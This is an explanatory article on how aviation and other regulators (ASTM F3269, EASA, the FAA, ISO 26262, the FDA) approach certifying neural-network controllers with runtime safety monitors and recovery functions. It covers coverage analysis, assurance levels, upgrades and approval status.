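*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) describes the second edition of the standard as it stood while the committee was still voting on it. The designer first lists the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate, such as a range of speeds or a sensor's field of view. Every operating point needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function, and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or disallow operation at that point.

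A drone might have two monitors and two recovery functions. Its obstacle sensor works at speeds up to 20 metres per second, and its map-based monitor works at heights above 30 metres. It can brake to a hover from speeds up to 15 metres per second, and its parachute needs at least 40 metres of height to open.

| Height and speed | Monitor | Recovery function | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, 25 m/s | map | parachute | allowed |
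| 20 m, 10 m/s | obstacle sensor | hover | allowed |
| 20 m, 18 m/s | obstacle sensor | none | disallowed |
| 35 m, 25 m/s | map | none | disallowed |

The drone is therefore not allowed to exceed 15 metres per second below 40 metres. Better monitors would not change this, because the gap is in the recovery functions. The same rule would exclude the badly damaged aircraft that only a neural network can fly, because it has no recovery function.

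The published edition keeps the idea but defines coverage more loosely, as the part of the operating domain where monitor coverage and recovery coverage both exist. That definition alone could count a point as covered even if the available recovery did not suit the fault that the monitor detects. For example, a drone might have a monitor that detects a failed motor and, as its recovery, a hover function that needs all the motors. The draft's word "suitable" rules this out, and a careful designer would require a suitable recovery anyway.

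### How much assurance the shield needs

In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the parts of the shield must meet the assurance level required for the function they bound. If a failure of the learned controller could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need level A. The published scope instead requires the level set by a safety assessment of the aircraft. The result is usually the same when only the shield can prevent a bad command from causing a crash, but the assessment can also account for where and how the aircraft flies.

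ARP4754A, one of the guides that the standard cites for this assessment, permits lower levels when two independent functions would both have to go wrong to cause a failure. If the failure would be catastrophic, one function can be at level A and the other at C, or both can be at B. If it would be hazardous, the next grade down, they can be at B and D, or both at C. Read strictly, these rules never let a function that contributes to a catastrophic failure fall below level C, so an entirely unassured network would not qualify, however good the shield is. In the hazardous case, a network at level D behind a shield at level B could qualify, and Dmitriev and colleagues think a network can meet level D if it no longer learns in operation.

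Many drones face lighter rules because a crash would endanger fewer people. The German Aerospace Center used this reasoning in a feasibility study of a cargo drone, which the ASTM committee adopted as an example. The shield ends the flight if the drone leaves a permitted area over unpopulated land. The drone can still crash, but the shield keeps the crash away from people, so the operation carries less risk than ordinary certified flight. An authority can then accept weaker evidence for everything else on board.

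### Upgrading the learned function

One aim of the 2021 edition, according to ASTM, is to minimise changes to the approval when developers upgrade the complex function after the first certification. This would suit developers who retrain a network every few months. But an upgrade that let the drone in the coverage example fly at 30 metres per second would take it beyond the conditions its designer had checked, so the coverage analysis would have to start again.

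The 2017 edition also advised manufacturers to design and test the complex function so that it performs as intended, and it treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the function was faulty. Suppose the old policy triggered a recovery once in 100 flights, and the new one does so on every flight with the same shield. If each recovery has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the expected failure rate rises from one in 100 million flights to one in a million. A safety assessment that relied on the old rate would no longer be valid.

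The standard also does not require developers to treat the complex function as a black box. Nagarajan and colleagues cite an argument from earlier work on small-aircraft autopilots that an authority could give partial credit for whatever assurance the function already has.

Following an ASTM standard counts toward approval only if the certifying authority accepts the standard as a means of showing compliance with its own rules. According to the 2017 edition, such acceptance was expected, but there was not yet any accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

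### Evidence about the model

EASA starts from the learned model, and its concept papers ask for learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and the matching tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data management, model training and model verification, which makes a W. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers must also give numerical limits on how well the model generalises, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, including rare cases.

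A limit on generalisation says how much worse the model could do on new inputs than on those used to assess it. In a simple version, a developer tests a fixed model on n independent cases drawn from the conditions of use. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 cases, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to one in a million would take 1.5 trillion cases by this formula, though about 3 million are enough if the model makes no errors.

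EASA's guidance does allow for a shield. The March 2024 edition of its concept paper has a separate section on "AI safety risk mitigation", for cases where learning assurance and explanations of the model's behaviour leave too much risk. The mitigation can be a monitor with a conventional backup, as in the ASTM standard, but here it supplements the evidence about the model. In the same edition, EASA anticipated limits on the use of networks at levels A and B and ruled out lowering the assurance level of the items that contain the network. ARP4754A would otherwise allow that reduction when there is an independent shield.

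EASA is less strict about some software used on the ground. In its September 2026 paper for the conference of civil aviation directors, EASA wrote that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. A shield also checks every command a policy issues, so supporters of shields could argue that the policy doesn't need qualification either. But the shield checks only whether a command is safe, not whether it is correct, and it has a fraction of a second to do so.

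A shield's monitor acts within one control cycle, but EASA also requires in-service monitoring of a whole fleet over months or years to detect declining performance, changes in the input data and unexpected behaviour. This could reveal that a shield intervenes more often every winter, for example, but it would not stop any particular aircraft from crashing.

### The proposed European rules

The concept papers are not binding. EASA published the first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the NPA as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

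EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a human:

| Level | What the AI does | Covered by NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | yes |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | yes |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | no |

A learned autopilot would probably fall under level 2 if a pilot oversees it and under level 3 if nobody does. But the proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' repost of the agency's announcement, lists reinforcement learning among the techniques that EASA will add later. A developer could therefore use the proposed rules for a network trained to imitate recorded flights, but not for one that learned by trial and error, even if the two behaved alike.

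EASA told the trade press that the first rules would also limit how critical an AI system's function may be. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that safety-related systems may not keep learning during operation. Developers must train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled and documented change process. Each new set of weights would go through that process, which differs from the ASTM standard's aim of quick upgrades behind an unchanged shield.

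The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that regulators should hold AI to the same standards as any other system on board, and that systems whose decision-making nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. A shield would not satisfy that objection, because the network behind it would be just as hard to follow.

Public comments on EASA's proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list dozens of rules that may need changes, including those on pilot licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes. Until both steps are complete, developers have no European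 rule for routinely certifying learned controllers.

### Reinforcement learning in the draft guidance

EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal, which is not in force, would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and level 3 systems. EASA did not specify in its announcement what a developer using reinforcement learning would have to show.

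According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the paper's opening chapters, learning assurance now includes checking whether the training scenarios, as well as the training data, are correct, complete and representative. This matters for reinforcement learning, which has no fixed dataset for an auditor to inspect because the training data depend on the simulator, the reward and the policy's actions. If the simulator never produces a gust above 15 metres per second, longer training will not expose the policy to one. The assurance method of Imrie and colleagues is one way to organise evidence that the scenarios and data meet these criteria.

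The blog post also says that EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so the agency aims for uncertainty that developers have bounded and can manage. A level 3 system needs either a person who supervises from a distance and steps in when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" that takes that person's place. The oversight system comes closest to a runtime shield, but the blog post puts it in a separate part of the framework from learning assurance, so it would add to the evidence about the model instead of replacing it.

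Another proposal would let an EASA board lower the required assurance level by one step if a developer demonstrated that an AI system brought a net safety benefit to flying. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. It would depend on the benefit of the AI system as a whole, which a shield could help demonstrate by preventing accidents but could not establish by itself.

### The United States and the joint standard

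The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 separates AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in operation. It favours starting with low-risk uses, gaining experience, and relying on industry standards where they exist. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not contain rules that a developer could comply with.

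The FAA has been more involved with run-time assurance than EASA has. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, co-wrote the paper on the draft ASTM standard and supplied one of its examples, an autopilot for small aircraft that continues to learn in flight. The pilot is a second backup behind the shield and can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. An example in an industry standard is not an approval, and this one depends on having a trained pilot on board. EASA's first rules would also forbid its learning in flight.

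The two agencies may eventually refer to the same technical standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the standards used in aircraft certification, are jointly drafting one for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports the same status from EUROCAE's website on 2 October. EASA said in its March 2024 paper that it would draw on this standard as it develops to specify how developers can meet its objectives. Once published, the standard would give developers a common process for assuring the model, but each authority would still have to accept it.

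### Cars and medical devices

Standards for road vehicles allow a larger difference between a function and its monitor than aviation does. ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Aviation's scale runs the other way. Engineers can divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts:

| Standard | Strictest case | Permitted splits |
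|---|---|---|
| ARP4754A (aircraft) | level A | A and C, or B and B |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | level D | D and no safety level, C and A, or B and B |

The first split for cars could describe a shield, because the monitor carries the whole safety requirement at level D and the function it supervises needs only ordinary quality management. But the split applies to faults, and a network that misses a pedestrian may be working as its developer built it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as those caused by a sensor's limitations in fog. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in vehicles, the developer must argue from evidence that the AI component is safe enough for its purpose, and a shield can be part of that argument.

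In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect appears later. In Europe, authorities must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it.

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software. Under IEC 62304, a safeguard outside the software can lower the software's safety class, so a pump with an independent hardware limit on the dose might need less evidence for its dosing program. IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, and it provides for a fallback mode when automatic control cannot continue.

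The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve upgrades in advance. A manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes to an AI model, how it will test them, and what results would be good enough. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's approach still requires fresh evidence about each new version of the model, whereas ASTM pursues the same goal with a shield that is supposed to make safety depend less on which version is running.

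### What authorities have approved

No aviation authority is publicly known to have approved a learned controller for a safety-critical role on the basis of a shield. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not cover. Those papers concern systems that support pilots and air traffic controllers. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of level 2 systems, or of level 3 systems that a human can override, before 2035. He gave 2050 as the date for systems that nobody can override.

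Learned controllers flew the X-62A in a research programme, with safety pilots as the backup. The neural-network example in the ASTM standard has a similar basis. Its developers have flown an experimental aircraft for about two decades with a human safety pilot as the final recovery function.

Authorities have been more willing to approve the recovery function. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which can choose a runway and land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. It activates when it detects the emergency or when a passenger presses a button. Autoland uses conventional software and takes over from a licensed pilot, whom the authority has examined separately. A shield for a neural network could use much the same equipment, but the authority would not have that separate evidence about the network.

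Waymo's driverless taxis rely heavily on neural networks, and California allowed them to carry passengers under state permits. The permits cover the whole service, and no regulator has certified a runtime shield as sufficient to ensure safety regardless of what the networks do.

In medicine, the nearest example is the iLet, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023. It starts with little more than the patient's weight and adapts its doses to glucose readings. Its algorithm is a designed formula that adjusts itself, not a trained neural network. The evidence included a 13-week randomised trial in 326 people, which compared the whole device with patients' usual care. A trial of that size can measure average glucose control well, but it cannot establish a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion hours. The FDA did not ask for that, because patients already face considerable risks when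 they dose insulin themselves.
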